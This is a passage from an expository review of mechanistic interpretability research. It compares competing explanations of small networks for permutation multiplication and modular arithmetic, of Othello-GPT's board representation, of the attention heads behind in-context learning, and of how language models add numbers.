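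Researchers can easily overlook that a second analysis may share the first one's assumptions. A difference of means and a linear probe both fail on the exclusive-or because the class means are equal, so using the probe to check the difference of means reveals nothing new. Activation patching would help, since it does not depend on the means. It also helps with head 0.2 in GELU-4L because it accounts for what later heads do to a signal, which direct logit attribution ignores. By contrast, Geng and colleagues computed three faithfulness scores from the same runs of each circuit. In about 8% of comparisons between circuits from the search methods on language models, all three scores ranked the worse circuit higher. Changing the formula did not remove the distortion that the replaced signals had caused in those runs.

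Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering. The intervention can then confirm that a feature matters, but it cannot reveal features that the first analysis missed. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others, so that one of several mechanisms looks like the only one. Patching every head avoids the selection problem, at least for mechanisms that a single head carries, because the researcher does not choose the heads in advance.

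In principle, a network could compute in a way that no tool could interpret by reading its activations. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step is correct, but the intermediate values can't be read in any simple way. Such calculations are generally too slow for practical use, which may be one reason to expect trained networks to use simpler formats.

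Lampinen and colleagues propose describing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In their two-feature network, for example, a researcher who keeps only the first two principal components and tests both outputs will see that accuracy on the hard feature has dropped to chance, and will know that the components leave something out. Testing only the easy output would give a perfect score and no sign of the omission.

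## Small networks that different teams explained differently

A team that has explained a network usually cannot know what it would have concluded if it had started with a different analysis. The closest thing to a comparison comes from small networks that several teams explained differently. The best documented cases are networks that multiply permutations and networks that add numbers around a circle, as on a clock face. Both tasks have a complete mathematical description, and researchers can test every possible input and inspect every neuron, so neither network size nor messy data can explain the disagreements.

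### Permutations, cosets and representations

A permutation is a reordering of a list, such as (3 2 1 4) for the numbers 1 to 4. Multiplying two permutations means reading the entries of the right one in the order given by the left one. The product of (4 3 2 1) and (3 2 1 4) is (4 1 2 3), because the fourth, third, second and first entries of the right-hand list are 4, 1, 2 and 3. Swapping the two permutations changes the product to (2 3 4 1). The 120 permutations of five items, with this multiplication, form the group S5.

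A subgroup is a smaller set within a group in which the product of any two members is also a member. Among the six permutations of three items, (1 2 3) and (1 3 2) form a subgroup, because both keep 1 in first place. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset, and the cosets divide the whole group into parts of equal size. The division depends on whether one multiplies on the left or the right.

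| Side of the fixed permutation | What members of a coset share | The three cosets |
|---|---|---|
| Right | The number in first place | (1 2 3), (1 3 2); (2 1 3), (2 3 1); (3 1 2), (3 2 1) |
| Left | The position of the number 1 | (1 2 3), (1 3 2); (2 1 3), (3 1 2); (2 3 1), (3 2 1) |

The even permutations, which take an even number of swaps to produce, also form a subgroup. It has two cosets, the even permutations and the odd ones.

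A representation assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the permutations. For S5, these can be the five-by-five matrices that shuffle five coordinates. Every shuffle leaves a vector with five equal entries unchanged, and removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation. It is irreducible, meaning that it does not split into smaller representations. The sign representation assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. S5 has seven irreducible representations, and any function on its 120 permutations is a weighted sum of their matrix entries, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. The group Fourier transform computes how much each representation contributes to that sum.

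### Matrices or cosets

The disputed networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. They take two permutations, a and b, and have to output their product ab. Each neuron adds a number that depends on a to a number that depends on b, then applies ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. A final matrix converts the neurons' outputs into a score for each of the 120 possible answers. The researchers trained on 40% of the 14,400 input pairs. Such networks memorise these pairs first and become accurate on the rest much later. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had described this effect in networks trained on small tables of this kind.

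Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network looks up the representation matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹). The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and c⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes c. For a matrix that shuffles five coordinates, the trace counts the coordinates that stay in place. This count is highest when abc⁻¹ leaves everything in place, which happens only when c is the right answer.

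The idea seems to have come from mathematics rather than a plot. Chughtai and colleagues say a conversation at a party sparked the project, and they credit Sam Marks, who took part in it, with the core of the algorithm. Their methods closely followed *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which used Fourier transforms to explain networks that add numbers.

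Most of their evidence came from measuring how much of the network lies in the directions that belong to each representation. In their main network, the sign and standard representations accounted for nearly all the variation in the input weights and 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. The neurons divided cleanly into 119 for the standard representation, 7 for the sign, and 2 that were always off. Removing the directions for ρ(ab) in the standard representation raised the loss from 0.00000238 to 7.55, worse than random guessing. Removing the directions for ρ(a) and ρ(b) made no difference.

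Chughtai and colleagues' account was weakest on how the network multiplies matrices. A layer of ReLU neurons adds numbers and sets negative results to zero, so it is not obvious how it could multiply two matrices. For the sign representation, they wrote out how four neurons multiply one sign by another. For the standard representation, they could read ρ(ab) off the activations but did not show how the neurons produce it. They said only that they expected a similar mechanism. The directions for ρ(ab) explained just 11.3% of the variation in the standard neurons.

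Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They found their main clue by looking closely at what enters each neuron before ReLU. In a histogram for one neuron, the numbers that depended on the left permutation took only a few distinct values, and each value belonged to one coset of a subgroup with 20 members. To check other neurons, the team defined a measure of coset concentration:

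C = (sum of the variances within each coset) / (variance over the whole group)

If a neuron's values are constant within each coset, C is 0. C can exceed 1 because the formula adds the variances within the cosets instead of averaging them. For the neuron in the histogram, C was 2.96 after 100,000 training steps and below 0.00001 after 130,000. S5 has only 156 subgroups, so the team could try all of them for every neuron. Over 99.2% of neurons had a C below 1 for some subgroup, and most of these had a C below 0.000001.

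Stander and colleagues analyze a neuron that combines two subgroups. H1 contains the permutations that keep 1 in first place, and H5 contains those that keep 5 in fifth place. The neuron sorts the left permutation a by the cosets of H1 and the right permutation b by the cosets of H5.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution from a, by the number in its first place | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
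| Contribution from b, by the position of its 5 | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Let k be the first entry of a, and let j be the position of 5 in b. The two contributions are 6 − 2k and 2j − 6, which sum to 2(j − k). The first entry of the product ab is the kth entry of b, which is 5 exactly when j = k. The sum is therefore zero exactly when the product starts with 5. For example, (2 1 3 4 5) contributes 2 and (1 5 2 3 4) contributes −2, and their product is (5 1 2 3 4).

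Because ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, this neuron outputs zero both when j = k and when j < k. A partner neuron with the opposite signs separates the two cases, since ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x. When either neuron is active, the output weights raise the scores of answers that do not start with 5. Neurons for all 25 combinations of a number and a position can together rule out every wrong answer.

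To test whether these neurons are sufficient for the task, the team removed neurons with poor coset concentration from 128 trained networks. Removing those with a C of 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 networks and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. This is weak evidence on its own because few neurons had a C that high, perhaps one per network on average. A stricter threshold of 0.00001 gives stronger evidence, since the median network then lost 24 of its 128 neurons and still answered every question correctly. The experiment shows that the neurons most concentrated on cosets are sufficient, but it doesn't rule out representation matrices in the network, because the same neurons are also concentrated on particular representations.

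Stander and colleagues accepted much of the earlier evidence but argued that cosets explain it equally well. For example, suppose a network's output score for a candidate answer c is the number of cosets that c shares with ab, where each coset contains the permutations with a given number in a given position. The score is then the number of positions in which ab and c agree. The trace of the five-by-five matrix for abc⁻¹ equals this number, and the trace in the standard representation is always one less. A correlation between the output scores and the trace therefore can't distinguish the two accounts.

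The team also looked for signs of matrix multiplication and found none beyond the sign representation. The output weights of neurons concentrated on the same coset had an average correlation of 81.4%. For neurons that shared only a type of subgroup, such as H1 and H2, the average was −0.2%, even though such neurons often belong to the same representation. This suggests that the network groups its neurons by coset.

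### What both accounts had left out

In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had not worked out how the neurons combine. The structure the paper describes is easiest to picture for permutations of four items, where it is the four corners of a tetrahedron, and every permutation moves the corners onto one another. For permutations of five items (S5) and the standard representation, it is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions.

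In this account, a permutation picks one of the points for each neuron, and the neuron's input depends on that point's position along a fixed line. The H1 and H5 neuron fits this description if the five points lie at 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 along the line. The neuron takes the position of the point that a picks and subtracts the position of the point that b picks. A complete circuit has a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs of points, and all 25 use the same line.

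Both earlier patterns follow from this. The position along the line is a weighted sum of the entries of a representation matrix, which is what Chughtai and colleagues had measured. Because there are only five points, all permutations that select the same point give the same value, so the neuron is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues prove that a function on the group has this form exactly when it has both properties. Each team therefore had an incomplete explanation of the same structure, so the dispute is not a clean case of non-identifiability.

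The new account also explained why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional one. Chughtai and colleagues had found this pattern but could not say why it occurred. Wu and colleagues calculated that the smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second. Ranking all the representations by the size of this set matched the order of how often networks learn them, while ranking by dimension had not.

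### Turning explanations into proofs

Wu and colleagues tested the accounts by turning them into compact proofs of the network's accuracy. The reasoning is that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee that it works without trying every input. For each account, they wrote a program that takes a network's weights and a description of what each neuron does. The program goes through four steps:

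1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates a minimum for the margin by which the idealised network scores the right answer above every wrong one.
3. It calculates a maximum for how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the input pairs for which the margin is larger than the difference. On these, the real network must be right.

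A false explanation cannot make the guaranteed accuracy too high, because the idealised network would differ too much from the real one. A good explanation also saves time. If all 25 neurons in a circuit use the same line, the idealised network has the same margin for every input, so the program can check it with a single run.

The team trained 100 networks on S5. Trying all the inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. The program based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, with guarantees close to 100% for roughly half of the networks and 0% for the rest. Many of the networks with a 0% guarantee did not fit the account, for instance because the neurons in a circuit did not all use the same line. Among the 55% of networks without such a deviation, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

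The program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network, though Wu's team regards a failed proof as only weak evidence against an explanation. Stander and colleagues had not specified every detail that a proof needs, such as how large a neuron's input is when it isn't zero, so Wu's team had to assume the worst about the missing details. They concede that some of these assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. They also wrote the programs for both their own account and its rival. The matrix account did no better, because it leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

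All 100 networks showed both the concentration on representations and the concentration on cosets, including the half that nobody could explain. A researcher who took either pattern as sufficient evidence would have declared all of them understood. Wu and colleagues noticed the gap in understanding only because their proofs failed.

They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to confirm the coset account, this time on 128 networks that add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups apart from the trivial ones, so the coset account cannot apply. The results still went in the same direction as before.

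| Intervention | Accuracy on S5 | Accuracy on addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the left and right input weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

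Stander and colleagues treated the effect of replacing ReLU with the absolute value as especially strong evidence, because it reduced the loss and the matrix account gave no reason to expect that. But the same replacement also reduced the loss on addition. Wu and colleagues explain this by writing ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. In their circuits the x/2 terms cancel across neurons, so switching to the absolute value roughly doubles the useful signal. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the fact that it passed them did little to favour it over other mechanisms.

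### Whether the first analysis decided the outcome

Stander and colleagues write that they quickly noticed the concentration on particular representations, the same pattern Chughtai's team had seen, and found the cosets only with further work. This history is therefore not a simple case of steering, in which starting with Fourier transforms led one team to matrices and starting with histograms led the other to cosets.

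Chughtai's team had plotted the input weights with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, and found clusters that matched the cosets of a subgroup with 12 members. The subgroup changed from one training run to the next, and t-SNE involves some randomness, so they doubted that the clusters meant anything and reported them in an appendix. Power and colleagues had already published a similar plot of output weights, in which the clusters were also cosets.

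Wu and colleagues list the steps that led to their account. They first confirmed that each neuron belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai's team had found, then looked for structure in the weights with which each neuron combines the matrix entries. They guessed one relationship by analogy with a known circuit for modular addition, and later found the five points by clustering. The work may have been less orderly than the list, but the list still shows that researchers could start from the Fourier view and find both the cosets and further structure.

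The hypothesis each team was testing may better explain the difference. Chughtai and colleagues seem to have had a candidate algorithm early on. Most of their tests measured how much of the network lay in the directions that the algorithm uses, and a network built on suitable cosets uses the same directions. The coset clusters were visible, but no test depended on them. If this is right, an early idea narrowed the later tests, a problem related to, but different from, the worry about default analyses.

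Three teams are also too few to separate the possible causes. The later teams had read the earlier papers, which gave them a reason to look for what those papers had missed. The three teams also differed in their mathematical tools and in how many networks they examined in detail. Nobody assigned them different starting points, so the case cannot show what would have happened if Chughtai's team had drawn the histograms first.

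### Modular addition from one algorithm to two and back

The same question has a longer history in modular addition, where the network receives two numbers and outputs the remainder of their sum after division by n. Nanda and colleagues explained small transformers trained on this task as performing rotations. The network places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πfa/n, where f is a whole number that they call a frequency. Adding b means turning further by the angle for b. The score for a candidate answer c is then proportional to

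cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)

which is highest when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high, so the network combines several. The team supported this account by examining weights and activations and by removing Fourier components, a test that uses the same coordinates in which they had described the mechanism.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, altered the transformer's attention and argued that this could change the algorithm. In one version the network learned how much attention to give each number, and in the other the attention was fixed and equal. They called the rotation algorithm the Clock and attributed it to the version with learned attention. With fixed attention, they argued, the network learns a different algorithm, the Pizza, which simply adds the two points on the circle as vectors:

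| Algorithm | What reaches the neurons, with angles α and β for the two numbers |
|---|---|
| Clock | (cos(α + β), sin(α + β)) |
| Pizza | (cos α + cos β, sin α + sin β) |

On a 12-hour clock face, the vector sum of 2 and 4 points at 3, and the vector sum of 8 and 10 points at 9. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so a Pizza network has to treat opposite directions as the same answer. The vectors for 12 and 6 cancel, so their sum contains no information. The usefulness of one frequency therefore depends on the distance between the two numbers, and the network needs other frequencies for the pairs that one handles poorly. The Clock doesn't have this weakness, but it has to multiply values that depend on one input by values that depend on the other. Zhong and colleagues proposed measures to distinguish the two algorithms and found both in the same network.

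This cast doubt on the hope that similar networks learn similar mechanisms. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, tried to reconcile the accounts by describing the networks more abstractly. They compared the networks with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. For example, if a whole number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder defines a coset, the set of all integers that leave that remainder, and 10 is the only number below 91 in both cosets.

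The theorem needs a modulus with suitable factors, but networks also learn addition modulo a prime. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets. With n = 66 and frequency 11, a neuron's wave repeats every six numbers, so it gives the same value to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With n = 67, the wave's period is no longer a whole number, but the neuron still responds mainly to numbers near the wave's peaks, and those numbers form an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies pick out different approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network combines them to find it.

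The team proved that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of n. For n = 59, their formula implies that five randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer ahead of every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies they counted in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve, for both prime and composite moduli. Approximate cosets also connect modular addition to the coset account of S5, which in its strict form could not apply to a prime modulus such as 53.

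Later that year, an overlapping team grouped neurons by frequency and studied each group as one object in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025). They ran PCA on each group's inputs to the ReLU and compared a Pizza network with a Clock network, both published by Zhong's team. The points formed a disc in the Pizza network, as the formula for vector addition implies, and the same disc in the Clock network. In both networks, the first two components explained more than 99% of the variance.

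The algebra behind the disc is short. Earlier work had found that a neuron's input is close to a sum of two waves, one for each number. If both waves have the same shift φ, the input is

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = cos φ (cos α + cos β) − sin φ (sin α + sin β)

The brackets contain the two Pizza coordinates, so the inputs to a group's neurons are mixtures of these two quantities, however many neurons there are and whatever their shifts. If the shifts for the two numbers are independent, four quantities are needed and the points form a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked the shifts in hundreds of trained networks. The shifts for the two numbers nearly always matched in networks with learned or fixed attention, although these two designs still differed by a small but statistically significant amount. The shifts did not match in a simpler design that receives the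 two numbers side by side, and there the torus appeared. The team concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in these networks.

How much this settles depends on what counts as the same algorithm. McCracken and colleagues had allowed that Clock and Pizza circuits could be quite different implementations of one abstract algorithm. The later paper no longer treats the Clock as a separate circuit, and it counts the torus as part of the same family because adding coordinates together turns it into the disc. A broad enough description makes almost any two networks look alike. The finding about Zhong's own networks does not have this problem, because it comes from directly comparing what reaches the neurons.

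Both 2025 papers began with the usual first step, using a Fourier transform to find each neuron's main frequency. They advanced on earlier work by then examining a whole group of neurons together. As with S5, what researchers examined after the Fourier transform seems to have mattered more than the decision to start with one.

### Modular multiplication

The choice of Fourier transform did matter in a closely related task, multiplying numbers modulo a prime. Small networks learn this too, but their algorithm had long seemed harder to interpret than the one for addition. Researchers found that the solutions involved all the frequencies, whereas addition needs only a few. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), they found this because they had used the Fourier transform that suits addition.

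Multiplication has a transform of its own, based on the fact that every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of one suitable number. Modulo 7, that number can be 3:

| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

To multiply 2 by 6 modulo 7, one can write them as 3² and 3³, add the exponents, and look up 3⁵, which gives 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Mathematicians call the exponent the discrete logarithm. When the researchers applied the transform that follows the exponents, only a few frequencies remained and the neurons fell into clear groups. The network turns multiplication into addition and then uses much the same method as the networks that add.

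The earlier measurements correctly showed that the frequencies are spread out under the transform for addition. The mistake was to treat this spread as a property of the network's algorithm. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to a default analysis hiding a mechanism from a field, since more than one group had reported the dense pattern and it disappeared under a different first transform. It is also unusually easy to correct, because group theory specifies which transform to use for multiplication.

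## Language model behaviours with competing explanations

Researchers who study larger models usually choose labels, metrics and tools without a theory of which ones suit the network. They have reached different conclusions about a model of the board game Othello and about how language models add and learn from examples in a prompt. In each case, the competing accounts correspond at least roughly to the different analyses that produced them.

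### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and every trapped disc changes colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received only lists of moves, with no rules or description of the board, and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. The team also trained a version on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so the model had not simply memorised games.

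Li and colleagues tested whether the activations encoded the board by training a probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares, not much better than 26.7% on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, compared with 25.4% on the untrained network. The team concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly. They then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probes decoded a different board, and the model's predictions changed to match the new board.

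Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, also probed the same trained model, but they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. The table gives the lowest error they found in any layer.

| Probe | Labels | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 25.0% |
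| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 0.4% |

The linear directions also worked for interventions. When the team flipped a disc by adding the matching direction to the residual stream, the model made an average of 0.10 errors about which moves were legal on the new board. The average was 0.12 with the more complicated method based on the nonlinear probe, and 2.72 with no intervention.

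The linear probes for black and white failed for the same reason that linear tools fail on the exclusive-or. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. The colour, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

colour = t × m

Suppose the network uses one direction to store whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A black disc then has a positive value on that direction on black's turns and a negative value on white's turns, and over many positions the two roughly cancel. This direction is therefore almost useless to a linear probe for colour, even though the direction and the turn together determine the colour exactly. In an earlier post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that a linear probe trained only on one player's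 turns was almost perfectly accurate, and that it worked reasonably well on the other player's turns if its output was reversed. Nanda suspects that the nonlinear probe extracted whose turn it was and whether the disc belonged to that player, then computed the exclusive-or of the two to get the colour.

Even an accuracy of 75% was weak evidence that the linear black-and-white probes had found a representation of the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared the probes with a classifier that is given which player placed a disc on each square but does not compute which discs have flipped. This classifier got 80% of squares right, more than the 74% that Garg measured for the linear probe. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the same kind of classifier reached 81% and the linear probe 99%. The linear probe with these relative labels closed 92% of the gap between the classifier and a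 perfect score, while a nonlinear probe with black-and-white labels closed 45%. Both shares would be smaller if the baseline classifier approximated the flips.

Nanda and colleagues say that their results do not contradict the earlier ones, and the main findings do agree. Both teams found the board in the model's activations and changed its moves by editing that representation, but they disagree about the representation's form. Li and colleagues correctly found that black and white were hard to read with a linear probe, but their conclusion that the representation was nonlinear held only for those labels. Nanda and colleagues describe this as a danger of "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white seem natural to a person looking at a board, but a network that has to predict both players' moves can reuse the same computation if it distinguishes "mine" from "yours". Both teams used probes,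 so the default that mattered was the choice of labels, and a better probe on the old labels would not have revealed the simpler description.

### How the second account came about

The 2023 paper presents the relative labels as its key insight and then reports the probe results, but Nanda had begun with direct logit attribution. It showed that a few late layers mattered but did not suggest a next step. Attention plots showed heads that attended only to every second move, but he did not recognise this as a clue to the answer at the time.

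Nanda made more progress with activation patching. He changed the last move of one game, which made a particular square illegal to play, and looked for activations that restored the square's original score. One neuron in layer 5 restored about 75% of the difference by itself. He examined the positions in which this neuron was most active. The positions made no sense in terms of black and white, but a clear pattern appeared once he swapped the colours on alternate moves. He trained a linear probe with relative labels only after seeing this pattern. The core work took about 20 hours.

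In this case, Nanda used mostly default tools to find a structure that another team's default labels had obscured. An analyst who had stopped after direct logit attribution and attention plots would have found nothing. Nanda had reason to keep looking because he already expected networks to represent features linearly and distrusted a result that seemed to need such a powerful probe. According to his post, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was computing something from a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one. Researchers had therefore still considered a linear representation possible despite the probe results.

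### Later work on the same board

The relative labels did not explain the whole model. Nanda and colleagues expected Othello-GPT to work out the board in earlier layers and the legal moves in later ones. But from about the middle of the game, the model sometimes had the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in a game, an increasing share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler circuit may be enough to find them. Editing the model's representation of the board still changed its predictions in this phase, which suggests that it uses the board as well. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) nevertheless summarises the literature as supporting a two-step procedure, in which the model updates the board and then uses it to choose moves.

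A model can represent the Othello board without using that representation to predict moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports experiments on smaller versions of Othello-GPT. A one-layer version had a linear representation of the board, but its move predictions did not causally depend on it. In a version with four layers and one attention head, the predictions did depend on the representation. A researcher who only ran probes would have drawn the same conclusion about both models.

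Concern about probing also led to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), which suggests that part of the earlier evidence may have been an artefact of the method. It covers seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, retrained on Othello, and presents its evidence for an internal board as more direct than the probe results.

The linear account has since been extended too. With 64 squares and three possible states, it consists of 192 separate directions, and nothing in it shows how they are related. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It also computes a matrix B from the model's activations, and scores a square s for a state c as

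score = rₛᵀ B f_c

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes. Its parameters were also enough to nearly recover the linear directions. Linear probes compressed to the same size with a standard method reached only 85% accuracy, so the improvement did not come from compression alone. The square vectors also reflected the layout of the board, which neither the model nor the probe was given. About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board.

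Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself multiplies square vectors by state vectors. They also note that a researcher must know what structure to look for before building such a probe. The three descriptions of the board therefore came from three sets of assumptions, much as each sparse autoencoder design recovers the concepts that fit the geometry it assumes. The later descriptions are more compact, but the latest one could still be replaced.

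### Learning from examples in a prompt

If a prompt lists ten countries with their capitals and then gives an eleventh country on its own, a language model will often answer with its capital, without being retrained for the task. This ability is called in-context learning, and researchers have attributed it to two kinds of attention head.

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and later "Ada" again, the head attends to "Lovelace" and raises its score as the next word. Researchers can find such heads from attention patterns alone. They give the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens. For each token in the second copy, they measure how much each head attends to the token that came after it in the first copy.

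In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. In small models without MLPs, induction heads appeared during training at the same time as in-context learning improved, and removing these heads made in-context learning worse. The team measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They noticed a problem with this metric when removing most other heads seemed to increase in-context learning. One explanation is that the damaged model is worse at ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens for which the context can help.

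Two other teams later found function-vector heads, which appear to carry a compact code for the task itself, such as "give the capital". Their method was a form of activation patching:

1. Record a head's average output on prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert the average output and measure how much the score of the right answer rises.

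An induction head has a distinctive attention pattern, which is easy to spot in an attention plot. A function-vector head is defined by the effect of its output, which an attention plot does not show. A researcher who starts with attention plots would therefore probably find induction heads first, even if function-vector heads matter more for the task.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured an induction score and a function-vector score for every head in seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2 and one Llama 2 model, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They classed the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads respectively. The two sets did not overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. But the scores were related, because in most models a typical function-vector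 head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads.

Yin and Steinhardt then disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, the effects were similar.

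Disabling induction heads lowered accuracy more than disabling random heads, which seemed to support the older account. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, accuracy then fell about as much as it did when random heads were disabled. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Earlier studies may therefore have credited induction heads with the effects of a few heads that belong to both groups.

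The result changed when Yin and Steinhardt compared predictions for the 50th and 500th tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had done. By this metric, disabling induction heads mattered more than disabling function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as models grew. They consider the metric the main reason for the disagreement, ahead of model size and the correlation between the two scores. Induction heads help more with predicting later tokens in long texts, and function-vector heads help more with tasks that a prompt demonstrates, so much of the conflict disappears when these two abilities have separate names. The accounts still conflict over the demonstrated tasks, where the evidence favours function-vector heads in larger models.

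The comparison may somewhat favour function-vector heads because of how the heads are scored. The function-vector score measures a causal effect on demonstrated tasks, whereas the induction score measures attention on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt tested mostly on tasks they had not used for scoring, but even those tasks are more like the scoring tasks than like random tokens. A fairer comparison would also select induction heads by their causal effect, for instance on how well the model continues repeated text. This objection does not explain why large models lost so little accuracy without their induction heads.

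The two kinds of head may also be related through training. In the seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never observed the reverse. They conjecture that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, which then replaces it.

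They also consider that these heads may keep performing induction alongside other functions, and that their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied. They find this less convincing because disabling function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. Their preferred conjecture doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores. A direct test would be to disable induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form. If the conjecture is right, describing a head as an induction head could be correct early in training and wrong later.

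### Addition

Researchers have explained how language models add numbers in terms of rotations, collections of simple rules, and parallel pathways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark first examined how three mid-sized models represent single numbers. They found that the numbers from 0 to 99 lie along a kind of helix, in which one part of the representation grows steadily with the number while other parts circle with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They argue that the models combine the helices of two numbers to produce the helix of the sum, which resembles the Clock account of modular addition in small networks.

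Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, first used causal analysis to find the circuit for arithmetic and then examined its neurons. Many neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling in a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fit the pattern. The team called this a "bag of heuristics" and concluded that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor recall memorised sums. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) used attribution graphs, which trace how learned features influence one another and the output. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum and another computed its last digit, 5.

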